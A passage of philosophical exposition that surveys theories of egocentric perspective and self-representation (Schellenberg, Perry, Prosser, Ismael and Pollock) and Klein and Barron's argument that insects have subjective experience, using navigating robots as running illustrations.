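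Skrzypulec (2023), in *Perspectival content of visual experiences*, doubts that a location can play this role and looks for a theory that respects four common intuitions. The first is that the perceiver has no visual appearance, such as a lamp's colour and shape. The second is that moving oneself feels different from seeing things move. The third is that things appear in directions relative to the perceiver's body. The fourth is that the layout of the visual field stays the same when a change of posture alters those directions, as when someone turns their torso while still looking at Buckingham Palace. Of the first two intuitions, the Minimal View fits only the first and Schwenkler's view only the second.

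Skrzypulec's solution is that the experiences we call visual are partly bodily. In the drum, the body that seems to spin is the body as the person feels it from the inside, through the senses of posture, movement and balance. The self is then present in the experience without having a visual appearance. This also explains Schwenkler's observation about attention. The moving stripes cause the feeling of turning, so looking hard at them strengthens it, while attending to the body gives more weight to signals that the body is still.

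In support, Skrzypulec uses an argument from Robert Briscoe about eyes that follow a moving object. The object's image stays at the same place on the retina, so the image alone does not show that the object is moving. Signals from the eye muscles show only that the eyes are turning. The system can represent the object's motion only by combining the two. The same is true of a robot whose camera pans to follow a target. The argument shows that perception needs information about the body, but a process could use that information without the body appearing in the resulting experience. Skrzypulec also claims only that the theory fits all four intuitions, so someone who rejects one of them has less reason to accept it.

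On this account, a representation of oneself still comes in through bodily awareness, which normally presents a body as one's own. A robot's joint sensors and gyroscope also provide information about only one body. This ensures that the readings are about the robot, but not that anything in the robot represents them as its own.

### Peacocke's degrees and Schellenberg's maps

In *The Mirror of the World* (2014), Peacocke distinguishes three degrees of self-representation. A creature at Degree 0 is conscious and represents places around it, but never represents anything as related to itself. At Degree 1 it perceives, for example, a tree as in front of it, and the content of that perception includes a primitive "me" but no concept of a self. At Degree 2 it has the concept "I".

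Schellenberg (2016), in *De Se Content and De Hinc Content*, calls the contents available at Degree 0 *de hinc*, Latin for "from here". They represent the world from "here" without representing oneself as the one who is here. A creature at Degree 0 could keep track of its position and have memories, but would remember that a place was warm, not that it had been somewhere warm. Klein and Barron use the same notion in their argument about insects.

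Schellenberg explains the idea with five maps of the same area that differ only in whether and how they mark a position. The right-hand column gives possible counterparts in a delivery robot that works in a fleet.

| Marker on the map | What the robot might store |
|---|---|
| None | A floor plan with no record of any robot's position |
| An unlabelled dot | The plan with one position on it, and nothing to connect that position with any particular machine |
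| A dot with a name, such as "Sam" | A fleet map with "Unit 7" at (2, 1) |
| A dot labelled "here" | The position that the robot's sensors keep updating and from which it plans every route |
| A dot labelled "me" | An entry that the robot uses in this way and also connects with what it learns about Unit 7 from outside |

Only the map with "me" has *de se* content in Schellenberg's sense. A creature with that map can represent others as angry with "me", not just as angry with Sam or angry at this place.

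Schellenberg argues that a creature can act and have a first-person perspective without representing itself as "me". The argument starts from the fact that a coin seen at an angle still looks round, and two equal trees at different distances look the same size. To perceive this, the perceiver must distinguish how a thing is from how it looks from a particular place. That requires treating that place as one of many from which one could see and act, a claim Schellenberg defended earlier in *Action and Self-Location in Perception* (2007).

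The simplest way to represent one's location is as the place from which one perceives things and would act on them. This requires an origin and a set of axes that depend on how one would move. When people tilt their heads, for example, things don't seem about to slide off the Earth, because "up" depends on how the body would move and not only on the angle of the head. The creature must be able to adjust its readiness to act if its location changes, though it need not actually move. Schellenberg argues that the origin need only be available to perception and action, and doesn't have to be labelled "me". Since we have perceptual states with this kind of content, called *de hinc* content, and act on them, such content is enough for intentional bodily action.

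A first-person perspective requires more than a location, because otherwise everything with a location would have a perspective. *De hinc* content is not enough either, because two perceivers in the same place, or one perceiver at different times, can perceive the same scene differently. Schellenberg adds the perceptual capacities that a subject uses to pick things out, such as the ability to tell red from other colours. These capacities are directed at things in the surroundings, so including them doesn't introduce a representation of the self.

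Peacocke accepts that a Degree 0 creature can be conscious, but denies that it performs bodily actions. The creature he describes drifts through a liquid, absorbs food, and releases chemicals when it gets close to something with a dangerous shape. He doesn't attribute *de se* content to it because nothing it does needs to be explained by such content. "That thing is in that direction from here" is enough to explain why it releases a chemical. He also thinks a creature could perceive space without any close link to moving its body, whereas Schellenberg thinks the capacities to perceive space and to act in it come together.

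Peacocke's example shows that a creature with a "here" need not move itself, but not that "here" would be inadequate for a creature that did. It seems adequate for Mitchell's golfer, because "move left of here" specifies the movement completely. Schellenberg's appeal to human action isn't conclusive either, because humans also have *de se* thoughts, which may contribute to their intentional actions even when their perceptual experience has no *de se* content. A robot that steers without *de se* thoughts avoids this problem, but it shows only that "here" can guide movement, not that the movement is intentional.

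### Where a navigating robot belongs

The labels in a robot's software do not determine what kind of map it has. Programmers often call a variable "self", but renaming it would not change the robot. An entry named "Unit 7" works as a "here" if the robot's planner starts every route from it. Calling the entry "here" would make no difference if nothing connected it to the robot's wheels and sensors.

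A robot that has only egocentric coordinates doesn't fit any of the five maps exactly. It may store the lamp's position as 4 units ahead and 3 to the right, but it has no entry for the point from which it measures these distances. Its "here" is implicit, much as the perceiver is on the Minimal View. A robot makes its "here" explicit when it works out its position and orientation on a floor plan. Standard navigation software does this, so many robots plausibly have the functional counterpart of the "here" map.

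The "me" map requires more than a "here." Suppose the fleet's server sends a robot a report that Unit 7 is leaking detergent, and that robot is Unit 7. If it has only a "here," it can plan a route from its current position and even set off to find Unit 7. But it can't apply the report to itself unless something connects "Unit 7" with the machine whose wheels it controls.

### The shopper with the leaking sugar

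Perry made this kind of case famous in 1979. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally he realised: "I was the shopper I was trying to catch." He then stopped following the trail and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

Perry had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that shopper was Perry. He might even have seen a man with a torn sack in a mirror, believed that this man was making a mess, and kept going. His behaviour changed only when he formed a belief that he would express with "I". Perry argued that replacing "I" with a name or description leaves the change unexplained. Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals, because their reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry concluded that some indexicals are essential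 to explaining action. For example, a professor who knows that the meeting starts at noon gets up only on realising that it starts now.

In an extreme case from David Lewis, two gods know every fact about their world that can be stated without indexicals. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thought that each god might still not know which of the two he was.

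Perry's claim about the shopper is compatible with his view that vision does not represent the perceiver. When he reaches for a cup, the information comes through his own eyes and guides his own arm, so it doesn't need to identify him as the one reaching. The trail of sugar, however, gave him information about a shopper who could have been anyone in the store. The leak report puts the robot in the same position.

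Many philosophers have drawn the stronger conclusion that no action is possible without indexical or *de se* thought. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Acting Without Me* that corporations act without having *de se* states, so such states are not necessary for action. Apple, for instance, lowers its prices because it wants to sell more phones.

One theory that Cappelen and Dever criticise is that first-person thought consists in representing the world in an egocentric space. The company Apple may have no location, and it doesn't organise its beliefs by how far things are from it. It could even have a policy of never recording information about itself and still buy cheap materials to make phones. One could define *de se* states as whatever states produce action, but Cappelen and Dever reply that the claim that action requires *de se* states would then be true by definition and uninteresting.

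Cappelen and Dever answer the objection that corporations don't really act by arguing that we explain and predict what corporations do, and blame them for it, just as we do with people. They also imagine discovering that each of us contains a staff, with a "hand division" that pulls the tendons whenever we decide to move a hand. We would conclude that action works in a surprising way, not that nobody had ever acted.

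Their argument is strong against the claim that every agent needs an egocentric space, but weaker against the claim that bodily action needs one. When Apple issues a press release, somebody has to type it on keys within their reach. Similarly, the server that runs a fleet of warehouse robots can move stock without having a location in the warehouse, but only because each robot tracks shelves and obstacles relative to its own wheels. The fleet as a whole needs no egocentric frame, although the individual robots do.

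### States that are egocentric but not indexical

Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, defends a version of Perry's claim limited to a class of actions that humans commonly perform. Prosser leaves open whether some other agent, such as a god outside space, could act without egocentric states, and agrees with Cappelen and Dever that indexicality itself is not what matters.

Suppose you believe of a distant place that it always rains there. You travel to it, thinking about it all the way, and on arrival you believe that it always rains here. Your belief about the place's weather has not changed, but now you open your umbrella. According to Prosser, you do so because you have also come to believe that you stand in a certain relation to the place. The word "here" indicates this second belief, but the belief isn't itself indexical. It represents a relation between a subject and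 its environment that determines how the two can interact.

"I" works in a similar way. If Smith and Jones both want Smith's arm to go up, Smith can simply raise it, while Jones has to reach over and lift it. Smith has a relation to Smith that Jones lacks, and it involves both control and perception.

Lewis's gods show why knowing about these relations is not enough. They know that Smith is near the door and that Smith can raise Smith's arm. Prosser thinks they lack a special kind of access to such facts, which only the subject of the relation can have. More facts of the same sort would not help. If a robot knows that Unit 7 is near the door but not that it is Unit 7, it gains nothing from learning Unit 7's serial number, because it would still need to know that the serial number is its own.

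Two features of Prosser's account make it easy to apply to machines. First, Prosser uses an undemanding notion of belief, on which something has a belief whenever attributing that belief helps to explain what it does. Second, "near", in the sense that matters for action, may not be strictly spatial. A small creature one metre from an object, a large creature ten metres away, and a creature in a virtual world with a functionally equivalent relation to a virtual object could all be near in the same sense. So lacking a physical location does not exclude a simulated agent.

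Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, doubts that indexical thoughts could explain Perry's cases in any thinker whose mind works by computation. By a thought, Ball means a mental representation, something like a sentence in the head. A mechanism that reasons with such representations must not treat two of them as the same symbol unless they have the same content. Otherwise it will make invalid inferences, such as concluding that something is both a cat and a dog from "that is a cat" and "that is a dog" when each "that" refers to a different animal.

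If the mechanism treats every mental "that" as the same symbol, it will reason badly, but if it treats them as different symbols, there is little reason to regard them as uses of a single indexical, any more than "Anna" and "Bill" are. The same problem arises for "here". If a robot stores "wet floor here" while in the loading bay and later stores "power socket here" at the charging station, and it treats both as concerning one place, it will infer that the place with the wet floor also has a power socket.

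Robots with egocentric memories avoid this mistake by updating the locations they have stored. By the time the robot reaches the charging station, the wet floor is stored at, say, (−12, 0), 12 units behind the robot, instead of at (0, 0). At any moment, (0, 0) stands for one place, although that place changes over time. Ball argues that no mechanism could both reuse one symbol and account for our mental lives. Updating does prevent this particular error, but it doesn't follow that the coordinates are indexical thoughts of the kind Perry's cases seem to require.

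"I" causes less trouble within a single thinker, since it refers to the same individual each time. It could work like a special name. Ball imagines a community without indexicals in which each person has an extra name, beginning with C, that speakers use only where English would have "I" or "he himself". Someone with amnesia who found out who they were could then announce, "Christopher is Rudolf Lingens!" A robot could have such a name too. The name's connection to the robot's own sensors and motors would matter, not its grammatical category.

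### Why a robot would need an "I"

Ismael and Pollock (2006), in *So You Think You Exist?*, ask what symbols a designer would have to give a robot for it to reason as flexibly as a human. They find that "here" and "now" come before "I". Vision gives the robot locations relative to an origin. The robot can't identify that origin by describing objects near it, because it needs the coordinate system to find any objects. So it needs a basic symbol for "here", along with symbols for directions such as "in front" and "up".

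The designer could instead build in a description of the robot's body, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed". Ismael and Pollock call this design brittle. If the description turned out to fit nothing, all the robot's beliefs about where things are would lose their support. A robot for unpredictable environments needs symbols that refer without relying on a description.

A robot that only observed its surroundings could represent them using just "here" and "now". According to Ismael and Pollock, it needs an "I" once it has goals for itself and must work out how to achieve them. A person's goal of relieving their hunger, for example, is a goal about themselves. To plan, the robot must also know what it can do, which means telling when it moves its arm from when something else moves it. It learns what it can do by remembering what happened when it tried before. The robot therefore needs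 a symbol for itself that links its goals, actions and memories.

Ismael and Pollock also describe a robot that has an "I" but no "here". It sees through fixed cameras in the corners of a room and thinks with a box of electronics on the ceiling, which controls hands that move about the floor on carts. Its cameras report positions in the room's own coordinates, so it doesn't need to locate anything relative to itself. It does need to learn which hands it controls, which it can do by comparing signals from the hands with the movements it sees. They doubt that this robot has a location at all. It can't be wherever its hands are, because it might get new hands every night and remember doing so.

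This robot represents itself without perceiving the room from any particular place, the reverse of an agent that has an egocentric frame but no symbol for itself. Because an "I" and an egocentric frame can each exist without the other, neither can be evidence that the other is present.

The need for a goal-related "I" is less clear than the need for "here". A controller can learn that a command lowers the gripper, or that battery charge rises after docking, without representing who issues the command or whose battery it is. The label "mine" would distinguish nothing if only one machine's commands and readings ever reached the controller, but it becomes useful when the controller also has to reason about other machines' commands and batteries. Ismael and Pollock have in mind general-purpose agents, which would often have to do this, so their conclusion is more secure for those agents than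 for simpler ones.

They then argue that the robot's "I" need not refer to anything, because it connects perception, goals and action equally well whether or not it does. They compare it to the moving pointer on a satellite navigation screen, which we could use in the same way whether we took it to stand for itself, the device or the device's location. They apply the same reasoning to humans and defend the view that there are no selves, which they call "nolipsism".

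Ismael and Pollock argue against the obvious reply that the robot's "I" refers to its body. They imagine a creature whose eyes are on long stalks, so that it takes itself to be a metre in front of its head, where there may be nothing physical. They say it can't simply be wrong about this, because giving up its belief about where it is would mean giving up every belief of the form "there is an apple in front of me", and with them all its knowledge of its surroundings.

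That seems too strong. If an engineer enters the position of a robot's camera wrongly by a metre, the robot will misjudge its own location and that of everything it sees. Correcting the offset shifts all the stored locations together without changing their arrangement. The stalk-eyed creature could make the same correction and conclude that it had been behind the eyes. The design argument for an "I" doesn't depend on nolipsism, so a reader can accept that a flexible robot needs such a symbol and still hold that the symbol refers to the machine.

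### An egocentric agent with no symbol for itself

A robot could store a lamp's location relative to its chassis, update that location as it moves, and steer by it without having a map, a name or any representation of itself as "I".

On the Minimal View, the robot leaves itself out of what it represents, as human vision does, and still has everything a perspective requires. If it lacks experience, that must be for another reason. Mitchell's account adds only that the robot needs an explicit "here" to represent things as coming towards it. Schwenkler argues that visual experience can represent the perceiver's location, not that it always does, so a point of view without this content remains possible, although a robot without any self-representation could not see itself as moving. Skrzypulec's account would also require the robot to represent the arrangement of its parts. Anchoring the frame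 to the chassis partly meets this requirement, but does not make the robot feel the chassis from the inside.

Schellenberg's position is the most favourable to the robot among those that set conditions on a first-person perspective. The robot's lack of a "me" doesn't count against it, though it would still need perceptual capacities and the consciousness that Schellenberg assumes in a subject. The robot is an awkward case for Peacocke because it has no *de se* content, so it could be at Degree 0 at most, and only if it is conscious, yet it moves around, which his Degree 0 creature does not. He would have to say either that the robot's steering involves a primitive "me" after all or that such steering is not bodily action in the relevant sense.

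Philosophers disagree about what the robot needs in order to act. For Cappelen and Dever, lacking an "I" does not prevent the robot from being an agent, and the egocentric frame is not what would make it one. Prosser gives the frame a larger role, because he thinks bodily action needs the kind of state that represents the lamp as within reach and is directly available for action. On Ball's argument, it would be better to ask which of the robot's internal states drive its behaviour than to look for an indexical symbol inside it. Ismael and Pollock would expect the robot to manage in a narrow range of tasks but fail as a general-purpose planner.

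Perry's case suggests a test of whether such a robot has a "me". A tester could show the robot its leaking tank in a mirror, or have the server report that the robot near the lamp is leaking, and see whether it stops and deals with its own tank. The robot would need more than the ability to steer, because the information arrives in the same form as information about any other robot. A hand-written rule that matched the robot's serial number would be enough to pass one such test, so it would be better evidence if the robot made the connection from several unfamiliar sources. A robot that failed every test could still use locations relative to itself to guide its movements, and so could still have a functional perspective.

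## The argument from animals: egocentric models and basic experience

A honeybee can fly to a patch of flowers and back to its hive, probably without representing itself as "I". The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron argue that bees and other insects nonetheless have experiences, because of how their brains model the world around a moving body. They build on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory of the vertebrate brain. All three try to link spatial organisation to experience, and we would need such a link to use evidence about a robot's spatial frame to judge whether it has experiences.

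### Separating one's own movement from the world's

When an animal turns its head to the left, everything it sees shifts to the right. It would see the same shift if it kept still and its surroundings turned to the right. An animal that couldn't tell the difference would mistake its own movements for movements of the world. Biologists use the term "re-afference" for the sensory changes that an animal causes by moving.

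An animal can use an efference copy to distinguish sensory changes caused by its own movement from other changes. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, describes the efference copy as a "carbon copy" of a movement command, which the brain sends to its sensory structures. The brain can use the copy to predict how the movement will affect the senses and discount that part of the change.

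The robot in the striped drum could use one to tell whether it or the drum is turning. When the stripes drift left at 30° per second, its camera shows only that u − v = 30, where u is the drum's anticlockwise rate of turning and v is the robot's. If the robot has just commanded a clockwise turn of 30° per second, it can predict that v = −30 and work out that u = 0, so the drum is at rest. If it has commanded no turn, it will predict that v = 0 and conclude that the drum is turning.

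The second conclusion could be wrong, because a motor command contains no information about outside forces. A gust of wind can turn a flying insect that has commanded no turn, so the insect needs other evidence, such as signals from its sense of its own posture and movement. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, point out that different senses contribute different information about how the body is moving. Combining this information in one central model is therefore more accurate than correcting each sense separately, and takes less computation.

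How much correction an animal needs depends on its senses. A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient needs little, but an eye that forms images is useless without correction. Vertebrate eyes also turn in the head, so, as with the panned camera, the place where an image falls on the retina doesn't determine the object's direction relative to the head or body.

In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), Merker notes that people experience a stable world in which they can act, but are not aware of the calculations that remove the effects of their moving eyes and head, or of the thousands of muscle movements that carry out their actions. He infers that consciousness arose to help mobile animals with centralised brains make decisions. The contrast between what people are and aren't aware of suggests that experience draws on information the brain has already corrected, but it doesn't show that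 making the correction produces experience.

### Merker's model of a body in a world

Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) starts from three questions an animal has to settle: which of its needs is most urgent (motivation), which object to approach or avoid (target selection), and which movement to make (action selection). The best target depends on the animal's needs, posture, current path and energy reserves. A thirsty deer might do better to run on to a pool ahead than to turn back to a slightly nearer one. Settling the three questions together is more efficient than settling them one by one, but it requires the brain to bring the relevant information into a common framework.

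Merker proposes that the upper brainstem of vertebrates produces a "reality simulation", in which a model of the body moves about in a model of the world. The superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain, contains stacked maps of space from sight, hearing and touch. Other structures nearby supply information about the animal's needs and possible actions. The modelled world stays still when the body moves, and the animal's needs influence which targets it selects. According to Merker, we experience this model as our own body and surroundings.

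The model's coordinates have their origin inside the modelled head, close to its eyes. Merker calls this origin the "ego-center" and thinks it is the position we occupy when we are conscious. In his view, it organises everything we perceive but cannot itself be perceived, "any more than an eye can see itself". Merker explains why the origin should be there in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013). Shifts of gaze usually come before other actions, with the hand following the eye, and they consist mostly of rotations of the eyes and head. If a cup appears 20° to the right of where someone is looking, a model centred in the head also gives how far they must turn to look at it.

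Merker's origin belongs to a model, so it needn't coincide with any anatomical point. This partly answers Gallagher's objection that no point in the eyes or the visual system could be the zero-point of perception. Merker's account is harder to reconcile with the experiments on head and torso, in which most people's judgements of left and right depended more on the torso. Merker could say that those judgements come from a different system, but then the ego-center would be the origin for gaze and not for egocentric space in general.

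Merker's theory requires more than spatial organisation, as the example of breathing shows. We breathe without noticing until blood gas levels go outside their normal range, when we feel suffocated and panic. Merker argues that this happens because breathing now affects what we need to do next. We may have to clear our airway or get out of a pit full of carbon dioxide.

### From the midbrain to the insect brain

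Barron and Klein extended the theory to insects in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, published in 2016. By "subjective experience" they mean basic awareness, without any reflection on being aware. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mobile animals with spatial senses must separate the changes they cause from changes in the world, and must choose between competing actions.
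2. In vertebrates, the midbrain and the structures connected to it do this by combining the senses, bodily needs, memory and movement in an integrated egocentric model.
3. These structures are enough for the capacity for subjective experience, even without the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.
4. They are enough because of what they do, not because of their anatomy or their number of neurons.
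5. Insect brains do the same thing.
6. Insects therefore have the capacity for subjective experience.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, describes this as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory of consciousness. The analogy is only as good as the theory, because insects and vertebrates have many similarities and differences, and only the theory identifies the similarity that matters.

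Merker himself did not include insects in 2007. He described their nervous systems as decentralised, with much of the control in clusters of neurons along the body. An ant's body can survive without its brain and, with suitable stimulation, still perform many complex behaviours. Klein and Barron consider this description outdated. Small lesions in specific parts of an insect's brain can abolish its voluntary behaviour, which suggests that the brain controls that behaviour.

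The argument centres on two parts of the insect brain. One is the central complex, which handles spatial information and organises movement. It uses polarised light, moving objects and the position of the body to help the insect hold a heading relative to something outside it, and can keep track of that heading for a while after the outside reference disappears. Insects can also remember the direction and distance they have travelled, much as a robot can keep track of a lamp from its own movements without a map. When an insect turns, its brain uses a copy of the motor command, called an efference copy, to cancel the visual effects of the turn.

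The mushroom bodies support memory and let the insect learn which objects are worth approaching. Signals about the insect's bodily state change how the mushroom bodies respond. Only hungry fruit flies learn about food or are attracted to stimuli associated with it. What an insect has learned about an object through the mushroom bodies influences whether it turns towards or away from the object's location, which is represented in the central complex.

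A honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human's. Klein and Barron think the smaller number matters only if it prevents the bee's brain from having the right organisation.

For Klein and Barron, neither spatially guided movement nor a central nervous system is enough alone for basic experience, so they exclude box jellyfish and the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and actively hunt, but each sense organ steers the nearby muscle separately and no central model combines their information. *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, has a centralised nervous system and can learn, but it has no spatial senses and can't locate itself or the things around it. When hungry, it moves more and disperses at random, whereas hungry ants, bees and rodents go back to places where they found food before.

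### The bee's decision problem

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, give a more abstract version of the argument that depends less on Merker's account of the midbrain. They start with a foraging bee, which must choose between nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home, and avoid predators and obstacles. Each option's value depends on the bee's hunger and its colony's needs. The reward for a successful trip comes only when the bee returns to the hive, and each action changes what the bee can do next.

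They model this as a multi-objective Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of the reinforcement-learning loop, and a multi-objective one has several kinds of reward, which the agent may not be able to add up into a single number.

A small example shows why adding can fail. Suppose a bee has time for one more trip and can bring back 10 units of nectar, 10 units of pollen, or 4 of each. The hive is short of both, so the trip is only as useful as the smaller of the two amounts. The mixed load is best because it scores 4 and the others score 0. But no weighted sum of nectar and pollen would rank it first. With a weight of 1 on each, the mixed load scores 8 and the others score 10, and changing the balance between the weights only puts one of the unmixed loads further ahead.

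Klein and Barron divide the bee's problem into estimating the value of each available action, choosing one, and then updating the estimates based on what happens. Their theory concerns only the estimating. For each action, the bee's brain has to produce a list of expected rewards, one for each objective. The list for flying to a patch of clover, for example, might give the nectar, pollen and danger to expect there. In reinforcement learning, the reward an agent expects to accumulate after taking an action is the action's *Q*-value, so each list is a *Q*-value with several components.

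To make these estimates, the brain needs sensory input, stored knowledge of what is valuable, and information about the body's state and the animal's movement. It can't interpret any of these fully without the others. The bee can't tell where the clover is without allowing for its own motion, or what reaching it would be worth without considering hunger and past experience. The information also arrives in different formats, since the eyes and the motor system use different coordinates.

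Klein and Barron propose that the brain transforms all of this into a common framework and computes the action values there. They call the mechanism that does this a "phenomenal interface" and the transformation π. The nematode, by contrast, has no common framework. It does combine the state of its body with what it senses, since food becomes less attractive to it once it has eaten, but its drives work largely in parallel and inhibit one another. Klein and Barron think this arrangement amounts to adding up weighted rewards, the method that fails in the example of the mixed load.

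Klein (2025), in *New work*, describes Merker's account as one instance of a more general theory, in which the framework can take whatever form works best for a particular body and its needs. It doesn't have to be a map with the animal marked on it. This flexibility lets a species evolve a new sense organ or pair of limbs without solving the whole problem again. It also means that blind people can have a phenomenal interface, although theirs must work differently from a sighted person's.

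### What correction and value add to a spatial frame

A patch of clover might be 40 metres ahead of a bee and 30 metres to its right. A list of such coordinates is an egocentric frame, but an idle forklift could have the same kind of list for the shelves around it. The phenomenal interface adds two things to this frame.

The first is correction for self-motion, which separates changes caused by the bee's own movement from changes in its surroundings. Klein and Barron adopt the mathematician Henri Poincaré's idea that the ways an animal corrects for its own movement have enough structure to define a space with an origin. The bee doesn't need to represent itself as being at the origin. It represents the world only "from here", a perspective Schellenberg calls *de hinc*.

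The second is subjective value. The same clover may attract a hungry bee but not a well-fed one, even though its coordinates are identical for both. Its attraction also depends on what each bee found there before. Value therefore helps explain how a location can matter to the animal at the centre of the frame, which the coordinates leave out. Value also distinguishes the bee from the sun-following solar panel, which behaves the same way whatever state it is in.

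Klein and Barron assume that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness, and then try to characterise what those structures do. They do not try to derive experience from correction and value, which are both functional features. Conscious experience includes a first-person perspective, a distinction between self and non-self, and the subjective value of things. They take counterparts of these features in the interface as evidence that they have described the right process.

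They compare their strategy to Thomas Hunt Morgan's early work in genetics. Morgan used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some traits tend to be inherited together, though he did not know how chromosomal material carried heredity. The comparison is a fair defence of working with an unproven assumption. But geneticists could check Morgan's explanation by counting inherited traits in successive generations, and researchers have no similar way to count a bee's experiences.

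Behaviour doesn't fill this gap, as Klein and Barron (2016) acknowledge in *Insect consciousness*. In one experiment, honeybees did better on a visual test when they could leave without choosing an answer, especially when the test was hard. The bees may have represented their own uncertainty, or they may have left by default whenever two options seemed equally attractive. Klein and Barron think no behavioural test will settle the matter without evidence about how the brain produces the behaviour.

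*Insect Consciousness*, a critical paper with a similar title, goes further by pointing out that robots can "have" knowledge that lets them navigate, while subjective experience has no specific functional definition. If so, describing what a brain does would not be enough to establish that it has experiences. Klein and Barron expect the apparent gap between function and experience to close as science advances. Someone who doubts that it will close could accept their whole account of how bees choose flowers and still ask whether bees experience anything.

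### Whether the midbrain is enough

The claim that people could be conscious without a cortex is the most disputed part of the argument. Merker relies partly on 750 epilepsy operations that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reviewed in 1954. They operated under local anaesthetic, and their patients stayed conscious and kept talking while the surgeons removed large pieces of cortex. Stimulating the cortex electrically sometimes set off seizures by accident. These included every kind except absence seizures, in which consciousness lapses for a few seconds. Penfield and Jasper concluded that the key mechanism of consciousness lies deeper in the brain.

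Merker adds evidence from animals. Rats that have lost their cortex still groom, play, swim and mate, and they do as well as other rats on several learning tests. He also cites evidence that children born without a cortex are conscious.

The operations show that consciousness doesn't depend on any of the pieces of cortex Penfield removed, but each patient kept the rest. Merker acknowledges that massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually leaves an adult in a vegetative state. He attributes this partly to the damage's effects on the brainstem, which normally receives input from the cortex. The rats show that an animal can behave coherently without a cortex, but Hill (2016), in *Insects*, objects that the behaviour the midbrain supports is much more primitive than the behaviour that seems to depend on consciousness.

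Studies of anaesthesia haven't settled the question either. Långsjö and colleagues found that people regain consciousness before most of the cortex has recovered, and that "only minimal cortical activity" was necessary. Klein and Barron emphasise that the activity was minimal, while the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson emphasises that some was still necessary.

The neuroscientist Brian Key maintained in 2016 that no scientifically plausible theory locates subjective experience in the midbrain. His claim is partly about what other researchers believe, and their views may be shifting. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* reports that a growing number are seriously considering whether consciousness originates below the cortex.

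Key also argues that a conscious nervous system must have networks that observe its own sensory processing. Klein and Barron reply that this comes close to putting a second brain inside the first. They add that insect brains already observe their own processing if that only means summarising sensory signals or feeding them back. In 2021, Key and colleagues made the requirement more precise in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, arguing that experience depends on a hierarchy of forward models, mechanisms that predict the results of a process before it finishes. They concluded that fruit flies lack the necessary wiring and so can't feel pain.

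Both sides therefore think that the computations matter more than which part of the brain performs them, but they disagree about which computations matter. More detailed maps of insect brains could show whether a fly has the hierarchy that Key and colleagues describe, but not whether experience requires one.

Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg suggest a compromise in which the mammalian cortex may have taken over functions that older structures performed in mammals' ancestors. Human consciousness might then need a cortex even though insect consciousness doesn't. Klein and Barron are open to this, but it would weaken their argument, because if the human midbrain is no longer enough for consciousness, the human evidence can't show that the kind of processing it shares with the insect brain is enough.

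Schilling and Cruse (2016), in *Avoid the hard problem*, prefer to ask about mental simulation, in which an animal uses an internal model to predict what would happen if it acted. A brain could use a model to steer without being able to test actions in it beforehand. Klein and Barron don't require the second ability. On their view, a brain can build its model continuously as the animal moves, without storing it or running it separately. They do point to signs of prediction in insects, such as dragonfly neurons that respond more strongly where a moving target is about to be. But this evidence doesn't fully meet Schilling and Cruse's concern, because predicting where prey will go is different from comparing possible responses to it.

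### Locating things without seeing them

Some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* describes how Pöppel, Held and Frost asked such patients to guess where a stimulus was and point to it. The patients located the stimuli correctly while insisting they couldn't see them, a condition now called blindsight.

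To point at a light, the patient must use egocentric information about where the light is relative to the body, yet the patient reports no experience of the light. According to *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, some of these patients can also tell stimuli apart by their form. People with spatial neglect, who fail to notice things on one side, still process many spatial properties without awareness. If Milner and Goodale are right that action and conscious seeing use separate pathways, something similar may happen in healthy people.

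These findings show that representing something's location egocentrically, and using that location to act, isn't enough for experiencing the thing. They are especially awkward for Merker, because the superior colliculus is intact in blindsight.

Klein and Barron reply that structures like the midbrain give an animal the capacity for experience, but the contents of that experience may depend on other parts of the brain. In humans, the visual cortex evidently contributes a great deal to those contents. A patient with blindsight is conscious, so the case doesn't show that someone could have the integrated model without having any experience. Klein and Barron also note that researchers disagree about whether some of these patients have a faint or unusual visual experience.

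A defender could add that the light never properly enters the integrated model. The patients in the pointing experiment had to guess when asked, whereas someone who sees a cup can reach for it when thirsty. On this account, the light's location guides the patient's arm without competing with other targets for control of behaviour.

Merker describes a finding that might explain this. Removing the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain makes the cat unresponsive to everything on its opposite side. If the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain is then removed too, the cat starts turning towards moving objects on its unresponsive side again. Losing the cortex had upset the balance between the two halves of the midbrain, so part of the apparent blindness came from a midbrain mechanism that no longer worked normally. An intact colliculus in a patient with blindsight may not be working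 normally either. The cat recovered only the ability to turn towards and approach things, though, and nobody knows whether it also recovered any visual experience.

The distinction between capacity and contents protects the theory, but it limits what a researcher could conclude from a single representation in a machine. Suppose the researcher finds that a robot stores the lamp's location relative to its chassis and steers by it. The patient with blindsight has a very similar state and reports no experience of what it represents, so to attribute experience to the robot, the researcher would need evidence about its whole system for combining perception, needs and action.

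### Robots and learning agents

Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, objected that Klein and Barron had defined subjective experience so broadly that some modern robots might meet the definition. Klein and Barron had said that, as far as they knew, no existing artefact did. But a robot can combine camera images with wheel and gyroscope readings, and head for its charging station when its battery is low. If a bee meets the definition, it is not obvious why such a robot would not.

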